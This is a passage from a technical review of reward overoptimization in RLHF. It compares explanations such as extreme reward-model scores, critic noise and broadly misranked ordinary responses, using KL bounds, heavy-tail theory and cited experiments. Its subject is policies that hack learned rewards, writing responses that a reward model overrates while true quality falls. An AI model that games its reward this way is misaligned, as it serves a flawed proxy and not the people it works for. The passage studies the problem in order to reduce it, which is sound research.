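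Wang, Lin and colleagues use B to control how far the policy moves. When they steer a model token by token, the reward acts at every step, and they prove that the KL divergence is at most T·B/β for responses of up to T tokens. With rewards between 0 and 2 and 1/β = 2, this limit is 512 nats for a 128-token response.

The limit on KL divergence is also loose in ordinary training. With B = 1 and the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used for PPO, it is 200 nats, or 100 nats for the sigmoid reward by the tighter calculation. At 200 nats, a response could become about 10⁸⁷ times as likely. Overoptimization can occur far below this limit. In the harmlessness experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, the raw-reward policy was already giving similar advice to different questions at about 14 nats. With B = 1, guaranteeing a KL divergence below 10 nats would require a β of at least 0.1. Bounding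 the reward can therefore delay hacking, but it doesn't rule it out.

The slope of the sigmoid probably matters more than its upper limit. At the reference score the slope is 1/4, so for small score differences a β of 0.005 has the same effect as a β of 0.02 with raw rewards. At 5 points above the reference, the same β is equivalent to about 0.75 with raw rewards. The KL penalty therefore becomes much stronger relative to the raw score as the policy's responses score higher. This could explain much of the difference in final win rates between the raw and sigmoid policies, since both used the same β.

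However, optimization strength isn't the only thing that matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference for measuring KL divergence, instead of always using the base policy. In theory, four rounds of this with β = 0.2 lead to the same optimal policy as one long run with β = 0.05. If only optimization strength mattered, some fixed β should therefore work as well as the resets.

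None did for a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarization task with a gold reward model. With resets, the policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family showed no such advantage, scoring 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. But the first result suggests that both the path training takes and how strongly it optimizes the reward can matter.

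### Less noisy training

Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards destabilize PPO's critic, the network that predicts the return at each token. Large rewards make returns more variable and therefore harder to predict. Poor predictions make the advantages unreliable, which leads to overly large policy updates. If so, bounding the reward could help even if the reward model ranked every response correctly.

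They support the idea with a theorem about the variance of returns. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, and each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1, then

Var(return) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

The variance of the return is limited because the return can't be larger than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and a quantity that stays within an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's squared width. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 400. But the PPO runs used γ = 1, where the formula gives no limit.

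The sigmoid could still reduce the variance of returns in those runs. The sigmoid reward arrives only at the last token, and with γ = 1 it enters every return once, undiscounted. Because it stays between 0 and 1, its own variance is at most 1/4, while the raw reward's variance could be far larger. The KL penalties add further variation.

Low variance doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overoptimization, though. Standardization keeps the variance of rewards near 1, but the policy trained on standardized rewards still collapsed. If variance explained the difference, reducing it from about 1 to 1/4 or less would have to raise the win rate from near zero to about 75%. Centering also reduces variance, but it did not help on its own in the experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues.

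Fu and colleagues also plotted the critic's loss during training, which was more stable with the sigmoid reward than with the raw reward. This comparison is hard to interpret because the loss is a squared error, which depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, if a critic explains half the variance of its returns, its loss is 2 when the returns have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.02 when they have a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of variance that the critic explains would be a fairer measure. It also matters whether the loss became unstable before or after the policy began to collapse, since a collapsing policy could make returns harder to predict.

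A bad critic also does not easily explain why the proxy reward rises while quality falls, because random errors in the advantages should slow progress on both. Training can move steadily toward responses that the reward model overrates only if the reward model makes mistakes. An unstable critic could still worsen overoptimization, for example by moving the policy further from the base policy for the same gain in proxy reward.

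### Training without a critic

Fu and colleagues tested their explanation with GRPO, which has no critic. With the same model and dataset as in their main PPO experiments, they saw no reward hacking even with raw rewards. The win rate declined slightly late in training, but the proxy reward declined with it. The sigmoid reward did only slightly better than the raw reward. Fu and colleagues attribute the stability to the absence of a critic.

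But GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the groups of five that the team used, no advantage can exceed 2, however high the score. This already limited the effect of the "raw" rewards on training, so the outlier account also predicts less hacking here. The falling proxy reward suggests another possibility, that these runs did not optimize against the reward model hard enough to expose its mistakes.

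Dr. GRPO provides a better test, because it has no critic and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ono and colleagues saw overoptimization with this method. Ackermann and colleagues also used it, with learned reward models on AlpacaFarm, and compared the policies' responses with reference responses:

| Policy size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
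|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The two smaller policies gained almost nothing without regularization, even though the team stopped each run early based on its win rate. Wang, Lin and colleagues provide further evidence with steering, which involves no training. Steering still led to hacking when they gave the raw reward enough weight, and a cap still helped. So overoptimization can occur, and a cap can help, without a critic.

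Training could be unstable for reasons unrelated to the critic. Gradient regularization, the method in the last column, penalizes the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models are more accurate for such policies. A reward model that gives very different scores to two nearly identical responses is probably wrong about at least one of them, and policies at a sharp peak in the reward produce more such pairs. In their summarization runs, the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell as the gradient shrank.

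This kind of error requires only a large difference in score between similar responses, not an extreme score. A sigmoid might help in a related way because it reduces differences between responses that score well above the reference. But Ackermann and colleagues note that their theory doesn't rule out a policy settling in a region where the reward is flat and wrong, and a sigmoid creates flat regions by design.

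Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of the advantage instead. If a bad response scores above its group's average, training makes it more likely, even if the score is ordinary. An extreme score can also reverse the signs of other responses' advantages. Suppose four responses have centered rewards of 0, 2, 2.5 and 40, where the middle two are decent and the last is gibberish. The average is 11.1, so Dr. GRPO discourages the first three. With the sigmoid reward, the average is 0.83, and both decent responses get positive advantages. The gibberish still gets the largest advantage, because no increasing transformation can push the highest-scoring response below the average.

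The team's remedy reduces the weight of responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's final layer. For each response, the smallest such change is

|advantage| / distance between the response's internal features and the group's average features.

The advantage is a weighted sum of those feature differences. Doubling all of a response's differences therefore doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction and leaves the result the same, so the method doesn't single out extreme scores. It still beat the alternatives in most of the team's comparisons. This shows that a method can reduce hacking without flattening extreme scores, though not that such scores are harmless.

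### Effort shifted to poorly answered prompts

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that a flattening reward encourages the policy to work on its worst answers. With the transformed rewards, the value of a one-point improvement depends on how good the answer already is:

| Change in centered reward | Gain in raw reward | Gain in sigmoid reward | Gain in log-sigmoid reward |
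|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.620 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

Improving a slightly weak answer raises the sigmoid reward about 8 times as much as improving a good one, and raises the log-sigmoid reward about 20 times as much. Only the log-sigmoid reward gives the policy much incentive to improve very bad answers.

With raw rewards, how much the policy changes on each prompt has little to do with the quality of its answers. Suppose the base policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The exact solution then raises the average score by s²/β, with a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats from the base policy. With β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats on a prompt with a standard deviation of 1 and 4.5 nats on one with a standard deviation of 3. The second prompt accounts for 90% of the total, even if the base policy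 already answers it well and answers the first one badly.

Moving some of that effort to the first prompt could raise the win rate even with a perfect reward model, which may partly explain why the log-sigmoid policies won more often.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a bounded, rule-based reward and grouped the test problems by the model's initial accuracy. Without regularization, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at step 1,000, but it fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in the other four groups. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose in all five groups. The declines are small, but they show that a policy can get worse on harder prompts while improving on easy ones, even when the reward is bounded.

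### Two populations of responses

A small calculation can show whether a sigmoid's success in reducing overoptimization reveals what kind of error caused it. It uses two prompts, each with three possible responses. On the first prompt, the reward model mistakenly gives a very rare response an enormous score. On the second, it overrates a fairly common bad response by a modest amount.

| Case | Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
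|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Typical | 89.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier | Good | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Outlier | Bad | 0.01% | 40 | −5 |
| Broad | Typical | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad | Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Broad | Bad | 10% | 2 | −1 |

The typical response is the reference, so its sigmoid reward is 0.5. In the outlier case, the good response gets 0.881 and the bad one gets almost 1. In the broad case, the good response gets 0.731 and the bad one gets 0.881.

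The useful comparison is with raw rewards at β = 4, which has the same effect as dividing every score by 4. The sigmoid's slope at the reference is also 1/4, so the two treat small differences near the reference alike. Only the sigmoid flattens high scores. Applying the exact solution gives these results:

| Training reward | Outlier: probability of bad response | Outlier: true reward | Broad: probability of bad response | Broad: true reward |
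|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.01% | 0.100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Raw, β = 1 | Nearly 100% | −5.000 | 40.8% | −0.258 |
| Raw, β = 4 | 67.4% | −3.320 | 15.1% | −0.033 |
| Sigmoid, β = 1 | 0.016% | 0.139 | 13.6% | −0.019 |

The sigmoid greatly reduces the harm in both cases. In the broad case it removes about 93% of the loss from training on raw rewards, even though the bad response scores only 2 and still has the highest score after the transformation. Someone who saw only the second and fourth rows of the table would conclude that the sigmoid works but couldn't tell which case was which, so a transformed reward's success is not enough to identify the cause of overoptimization.

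Rescaling helps distinguish the cases. In the broad case, dividing the scores by 4 removes about 87% of the loss, nearly as much as the sigmoid does. In the outlier case, the policy still writes the bad response most of the time after this rescaling, because a score of 10 is still large enough to overcome a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The success of min-max rescaling and stronger KL penalties in the experiments by Fu and colleagues is therefore hard to reconcile with the outlier account.

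Weakening the KL penalty shows how little protection the bound itself gives:

| Sigmoid reward | True reward, outlier case | True reward, broad case |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.139 | −0.019 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.818 | −0.554 |
| β = 0.005 | −5.000 | −1.000 |

At β = 0.005, the bad response becomes more likely than the good one in both cases. In the outlier case, its sigmoid reward is only 0.119 higher, but dividing by 0.005 turns this gap into 23.8 nats, which is more than the 6.9 nats needed to offset its 1,000 times lower base probability.

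The two cases also differ in the best true reward that training can reach. In the outlier case, raw rewards raise it to at most about 0.106 at any β, while the sigmoid raises it to about 0.94 when β is near 0.06. In the broad case, neither reward ever improves on the base policy. Fu and colleagues found that the best checkpoints from raw and sigmoid rewards were about equally good, which doesn't look like the outlier case.

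The exact solution accounts for every response, however, while PPO learns only from the responses it samples. If it samples one response for each of 33,000 prompts, it would draw a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 only about three times, unless training had already made that response more common. A real policy could therefore reach its peak before it sampled the bad response. The broad case is also unrealistic in that its true reward falls from the start of training.

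### What a comparison at equal KL divergence can show

Defenders of the outlier account can reply that the log-sigmoid reward still did better when Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. If a transformed reward acted only like a higher β, its policies would have fallen on the same curve as the raw-reward policies. The team trained every policy for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence.

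The same comparison is possible for the two calculated cases. For each one, choose the β at which raw rewards give the same KL divergence as the sigmoid reward with β = 1:

| Case | KL divergence (nats) | Matching β for raw rewards | True reward, raw | True reward, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0.0080 | 11.9 | 0.102 | 0.139 |
| Broad | 0.0093 | 5.1 | −0.025 | −0.019 |

In the outlier case, the sigmoid improves on the base policy by 0.040, while the raw reward improves on it by only 0.002 because raw rewards still put most of the incentive on the bad response. The sigmoid has a smaller advantage in the broad case, where the good response is 1 point above the typical one and the bad response is 1 point above the good one. The sigmoid shrinks the second gap more than the first, so it favours the bad response less strongly than raw rewards do. The sigmoid also does better under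 stronger optimization, with a true reward of −0.55 at 1.24 nats, compared with −0.62 for raw rewards.

If a transformed reward does better than the original at equal KL divergence, a uniform slowdown in optimization can't be the whole explanation. But this result doesn't show that the responses responsible for overoptimization were rare or had extreme scores. The size of the advantage would be more informative, though to judge it, we would need to know how much a transformation should help under broad misalignment.

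The comparison also doesn't rule out the other two explanations. It matches the average KL divergence across prompts, not the KL divergence on each prompt. Two policies could both average 10 nats on a pair of prompts, one with 10 nats on each and the other with 1 and 19. The first might win more often because it improved both answers. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also trained with PPO, so noisier updates could have changed the raw-reward policies in ways that increased KL divergence without improving the answers.

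Training against the gold reward model would help to separate these possibilities. The proxy and true rewards would be identical, so the policy would have no mistaken scores to exploit. If policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward still had higher win rates at equal KL divergence, that part of the advantage would have to come from steadier training, a better distribution of effort, or a closer match between the reward and the win rate. Only an additional advantage with the learned reward model would be evidence about its errors, and it would not show whether those errors were extreme or ordinary.

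## Whether reward model errors lie in the extreme tail

The outlier account is partly a claim about the reward model, so researchers can test it without transforming any rewards. They can score many responses from a base policy and measure how often very high scores occur. They can then compare the result with how common such scores would have to be, in theory, for a KL penalty to fail.

### Heavy and light tails

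Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, in which a reward R has a heavy upper tail if P(R > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. This means that e^(tx) · P(R > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0, and a tail that doesn't meet this condition is called light.

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a power law such as P(R > x) = 1/x³ has a heavy one. A normally distributed score exceeds its mean by more than 10 standard deviations about once in 10²³ attempts. Under this power law, a score exceeds 10 once in 1,000 attempts.

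Strictly speaking, no reward model's scores have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many texts below a given length and one of them has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Suppose a policy copies the base policy except that it writes more of the responses scoring above some high threshold t. It raises their total probability to c/t and keeps their relative frequencies the same. Each of these responses scores at least t, so the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

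(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(R > t)],

where P(R > t) is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. As t rises, the first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm grows because the responses become rarer, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. With c = 10, the KL divergence in nats is:

| Threshold | Share of responses above it after the change | Power-law tail, 1/x³ | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
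|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the power law, the policy can gain 10 points, or 10,000, with arbitrarily little KL divergence, and the true reward may not improve at all. If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, so almost all of the gain must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

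Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a light tail, limiting KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the base policy writes a relevant response once in a billion attempts under the power law, so PPO would almost never sample one. Kwa and colleagues themselves think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find one of these low-KL policies.

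Bounding the reward of each response prevents this. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that changes 1% of its responses can raise its average reward by at most 0.01. To raise a predicted win rate from 50% to 90%, it has to move at least 40% of its probability, which by Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats. That is small, but the required divergence no longer approaches zero as the policy turns to rarer responses.

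The bound has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a sigmoid to the expected reward doesn't help. Suppose a policy's responses score 1,000 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 10, and the sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995, almost the maximum. Applying the sigmoid to each response before averaging gives only 0.505. Applying it to the average may even make the problem worse, because once the average is high, almost the only way left to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence, which favours policies that get their reward from very rare responses.

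### Independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If the true reward and the error are independent under the base policy, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the exact solution grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The exponential formula shows why. The weight of each response splits into two factors:

exp(r/β) = exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β).

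If the error e is independent of the true reward r*, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The policy therefore has the same distribution of true reward as if it had trained on the true reward at the same β. The errors add KL divergence without lowering the true reward. In the covariance formula for the exact solution, Cov(r*, e) stays at zero, so the true reward never falls.

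This argument requires exp(e/β) to have a finite average, but individual errors can still be very large. Suppose the error is 40 for one response in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, regardless of quality. The policy would then produce mostly overrated responses, but they would be no worse on average than the others. For extreme errors to lower the true reward of the exact solution, they must fall mainly on bad responses.

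Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n sampling. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses eventually returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. At very high thresholds, almost every response that passes does so because of a huge error. True reward can therefore rise and then fall even though the errors are unrelated to quality. Applying a sigmoid to the proxy reward would not prevent this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

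### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, each of which began with five random tokens and was at most 133 tokens long.

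The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on texts generated by Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. The team gives this result less weight because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a generator of random tokens.

Samples of this size provide little information about very rare responses. If Llama wrote some kind of text once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 16,000 texts would have about an 85% chance of missing it. The team therefore also searched for high-scoring texts with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. The method was originally designed to find prompts that bypass a chat model's safeguards.

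The highest-scoring text received 2.24, about 2.57 points above Llama's average, but Llama's probability of writing it was roughly e^(−1340). A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise responded like Llama would raise the average score by about 0.026 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Keeping only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's own responses would give the same KL divergence. If the scores are normally distributed, this would raise the average by more than 4.6 standard deviations.

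The search therefore found nothing like the enormous gains for little KL divergence that heavy tails allow. But it covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and it did not favour text that Llama would plausibly generate. A fluent response with the same score would require far less KL divergence.

These measurements are also of proxy rewards rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed proxy strong evidence of light-tailed error, because large errors would show up in the proxy unless large true rewards in the opposite direction cancelled them out. But a few badly overrated responses would be enough for the outlier account, and they would not have to form a heavy tail.

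### Newer evidence on tails

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested are old and small by current standards. Research from 2026 adds some evidence but doesn't include a comparable survey of current reward models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made rewards heavy-tailed artificially, for example by stretching the scores without changing their order. They replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which increases more when rare responses become much more common. Raising the total probability of a set of responses from one in a billion to 1% adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence, but 11.5 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. In their experiments, proxy and gold rewards agreed better under higher-order Rényi penalties than under the KL penalty. This supports the theory of heavy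 tails, but because the tails were artificial, it doesn't show that ordinary reward models have them.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found that they varied widely. But they scale scores to between 0 and 1 and use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. In their model, the probability of scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), where a larger κ means a heavier tail. For example, 10% of responses come within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 2, and practically none do when κ = 0.1. A large κ therefore means that top scores are common, whereas the outlier account requires them to be rare.

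Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026) showed this in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, using toxicity scores for text from four language models. The study's tail index is above 0 for heavy power-law tails, 0 for exponential-type tails and below 0 for tails with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

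Zhou also found apparently heavy tails, with indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, when the scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. A standard test rejected the fitted tail model for three of the four language models. After converting the probabilities to log-odds and looking further into the tail, Zhou got good fits with indices between −0.18 and 0. A tail estimate therefore depends on the scale of the scores, even though converting them to log-odds doesn't change their order.

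Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail model of this kind or check whether the result was stable across thresholds. Their sample of Llama texts was still large enough to be useful. If the model fits, the top 5% of the 16,000 scores (800 scores) would determine an index near 0 to within about 0.07, by Zhou's formula. The shape of the tail beyond the range of the sample is more uncertain.

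### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues point out that their measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, since it should keep rising if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. They think errors probably depend on quality. Optimizing for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly but that make the response worse. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails than open ones.

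They give an example of light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality but still cause trouble. The true reward follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all others, the error is zero. Selecting responses by their proxy reward then gives these averages:

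| Responses kept | Share of all responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Proxy reward above 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Proxy reward above 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| Proxy reward above 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Proxy reward above 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

True reward rises and then falls by more than half, although nothing in the example is extreme. The reward model scores middling responses less accurately than very good ones, so middling responses that happen to be scored too high fill the top of the ranking. These are ordinary responses that the base policy often produces. The example therefore fits the broad-misalignment account better than the outlier account.

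*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) measures the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring options, mostly assuming independent errors. When the errors are normally distributed, this correlation fades very slowly. It can become negative when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true reward.

They also construct a worst case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. Selecting ever higher proxy rewards then drives the true reward toward minus infinity.

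Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In one, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with any covariance. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is then approximately

m · (Var(r*) + Cov(r*, e)) / Var(r).

If the true reward varies more than the error, the numerator is always positive and the true reward grows without limit, but its correlation with the proxy among the selected responses still approaches zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign Goodhart, and they conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That is true when the error and the true reward are jointly normal and the error varies less, but not for light tails in general, as the example with inaccurate scores for middling responses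 shows.

If the error and the true reward are jointly normal, optimization never makes the true reward rise first and fall later. It falls from the start if the error varies more than the true reward and the two are negatively correlated strongly enough. The curves that Gao and colleagues found rise and then fall, so they require errors with heavier tails or a less regular relationship to the true reward.

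In the other case, the true reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the errors have a power-law tail, with the largest errors mostly going to the worst responses. As the proxy reward threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it falls toward zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error tail is lighter. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about 10⁻⁴. If that probability is 1/x⁴, the average is about 10⁻⁸.

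This difference comes from using the same threshold for both tails. About one response in 10,000 passes it in the heavier-tailed case, compared with one in 100 million in the lighter-tailed case. If we keep the top one in 100 million in each case, the average true reward is about 10⁻⁸ in both. So when selection is equally strong, and KL divergence is therefore equal, the weight of the tail has practically no effect on the average true reward, which is low because the reward model overrates the worst responses most.

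### Errors among the highest-ranked responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the "high-reward tail". This doesn't support the outlier account, because their theorem assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy only reshuffles them, which rules out extreme scores.

For the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the expected true reward is

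∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where q(u) is the true reward of a response whose proxy reward is u. The factor e^(u/β) gives more weight to responses with high proxy rewards. The share of the weight on the top of the proxy's ranking grows quickly:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Weight on the top 10% | Weight on the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 63% | 0.7% |
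| 0.01 | 3.6 | More than 99.9% | Practically 0 |

At 3.6 nats, the ranking of the bottom 90% hardly matters. But the base policy writes a top-10% response once in 10 attempts, and no score can exceed 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues find that correctly ranking the top 40% is enough to come close to the best possible win rate. The "tail" in this theorem can therefore include a large share of ordinary responses. The theorem supports an explanation based on ranking errors near the top, which a sigmoid would not correct.

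The theorem also assumes that the proxy reward depends only on the true reward, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This excludes a reward model that scores the longer one higher. The formula gives the most weight to high proxy rewards, not high true rewards, so a bad response at the top of the proxy's ranking does more harm than misordering two excellent ones.

The team also measured where a grader makes its mistakes. The grader was a language model that checked responses against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, so it stayed between 0 and 1. The grader's preference matched the judge's on 40.3% of response pairs from Qwen3-8B, the stronger of two models, and on 66.2% of pairs from the weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base.

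Ties counted as mistakes, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Some of the gap may come from good responses meeting the same criteria. After the team refined the criteria by comparing four pairs of excellent responses, the figures rose to 49.2% and 68.9%. Training on refined criteria also delayed overoptimization. These errors involve good responses, but not extreme scores.

### Dispersed hidden states

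The strongest direct case for the outlier account comes from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They look for the cause of unreliable scores inside the reward model. The score is the product of the final layer's weights W and the hidden state h, the model's internal summary of the prompt and response:

r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖W‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps rewarding larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses. Hong and colleagues found that ‖W‖ stays near 1 during training, so the gaps grow mainly through the hidden states. The differences between hidden states became larger and more variable, with a long tail of large values. The team argues that this dispersion makes the reward model overconfident and less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

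Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty to the reward model's loss:

λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

They describe it as a penalty on abnormally large scores, but the formula squares the average score, not the individual scores. A batch with scores of 20, −20, 1 and −1 gets no penalty, while a batch with four scores of 2 gets a penalty of 4λ. The penalty pushes every score in a batch in the same direction, including scores that are already very low, so it works more like centering than a cap. In the experiments, it did reduce the spread of the hidden states' lengths.

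Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM, which served as the gold standard. They tested the trained models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. They use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model becomes more accurate on familiar data but stops improving on other data, which is usually called overfitting.

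One standard reward model's rank correlation with the gold scores on new prompts fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models. BSR gave the best agreement with the gold model in all four settings. A loss that pushed the scores further apart did worse than the standard one, as the team's explanation predicts. But a loss that divided out the size of the scores also did worse, so their size seems to carry useful information.

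The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a method without a critic that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the BSR model. This is more direct evidence about reward model errors than a successful cap on the reward, because the team changed the reward model itself and did not transform the reward used to train the policy.

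In a larger test without a gold model, the team used reward models with 8 billion parameters and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate was 8.41% with the standard model and 9.02% with BSR. Average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337, which suggests that BSR reduced a preference for long answers. Length is an ordinary feature, so this improvement fits the broad-misalignment account well.

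On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the version of BSR used in that run raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 85.0%. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 70.2% compared with 70.1%. BSR therefore changed which responses the reward model ranked correctly, including in comparisons that depend on subtle differences. These ranking changes, fewer extreme scores, or both could explain the better policies. Correcting only the standard reward model's extreme scores would show how much those scores contributed.

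## Overoptimization of rewards that are already bounded

We can also test the outlier account in cases where extreme scores can't matter, either because the optimization method ignores the size of scores or because the reward is bounded from the start. If true reward still falls in these cases, something other than extreme scores can cause overoptimization.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so Gao and colleagues could recenter and rescale their reward models' scores after the experiments without changing the best-of-n results. Gold reward still rose and then fell as n increased. The selected responses may have had extreme scores, but they would have been selected with any score above the second-highest.

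This result doesn't rule out rare responses as the cause, because quite rare responses can still dominate best-of-n, though one-in-a-billion responses can't. With n = 1,000, the winner usually comes from roughly the top 0.1% of the base policy's responses. A type of response that the base policy writes with probability p appears among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To supply half of the winners at n = 1,000, it must therefore make up at least one in about 1,400 of the base policy's responses. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, the minimum falls to one in about 87,000.

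A cap could prevent overoptimization even here. Suppose it gives the top 1% of responses the same score, and best-of-n chooses among tied responses at random. Then no response can become more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, however large n is, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If gold reward starts to fall only beyond that point, the cap prevents the fall, even though best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores and not their size.

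Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-n with PPO at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL divergence, and the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher. If the size of extreme scores caused most of the damage, PPO should have done clearly worse, because its updates depend on the size of the scores. The comparison is only suggestive, since PPO implementations often standardize advantages, which makes them less sensitive to the scale of the scores.

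### Rubric rewards with a weak and a strong grader

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to one prompt, such as whether an answer lists at least three symptoms. A language model grades each response, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met, which always lies between 0 and 1.

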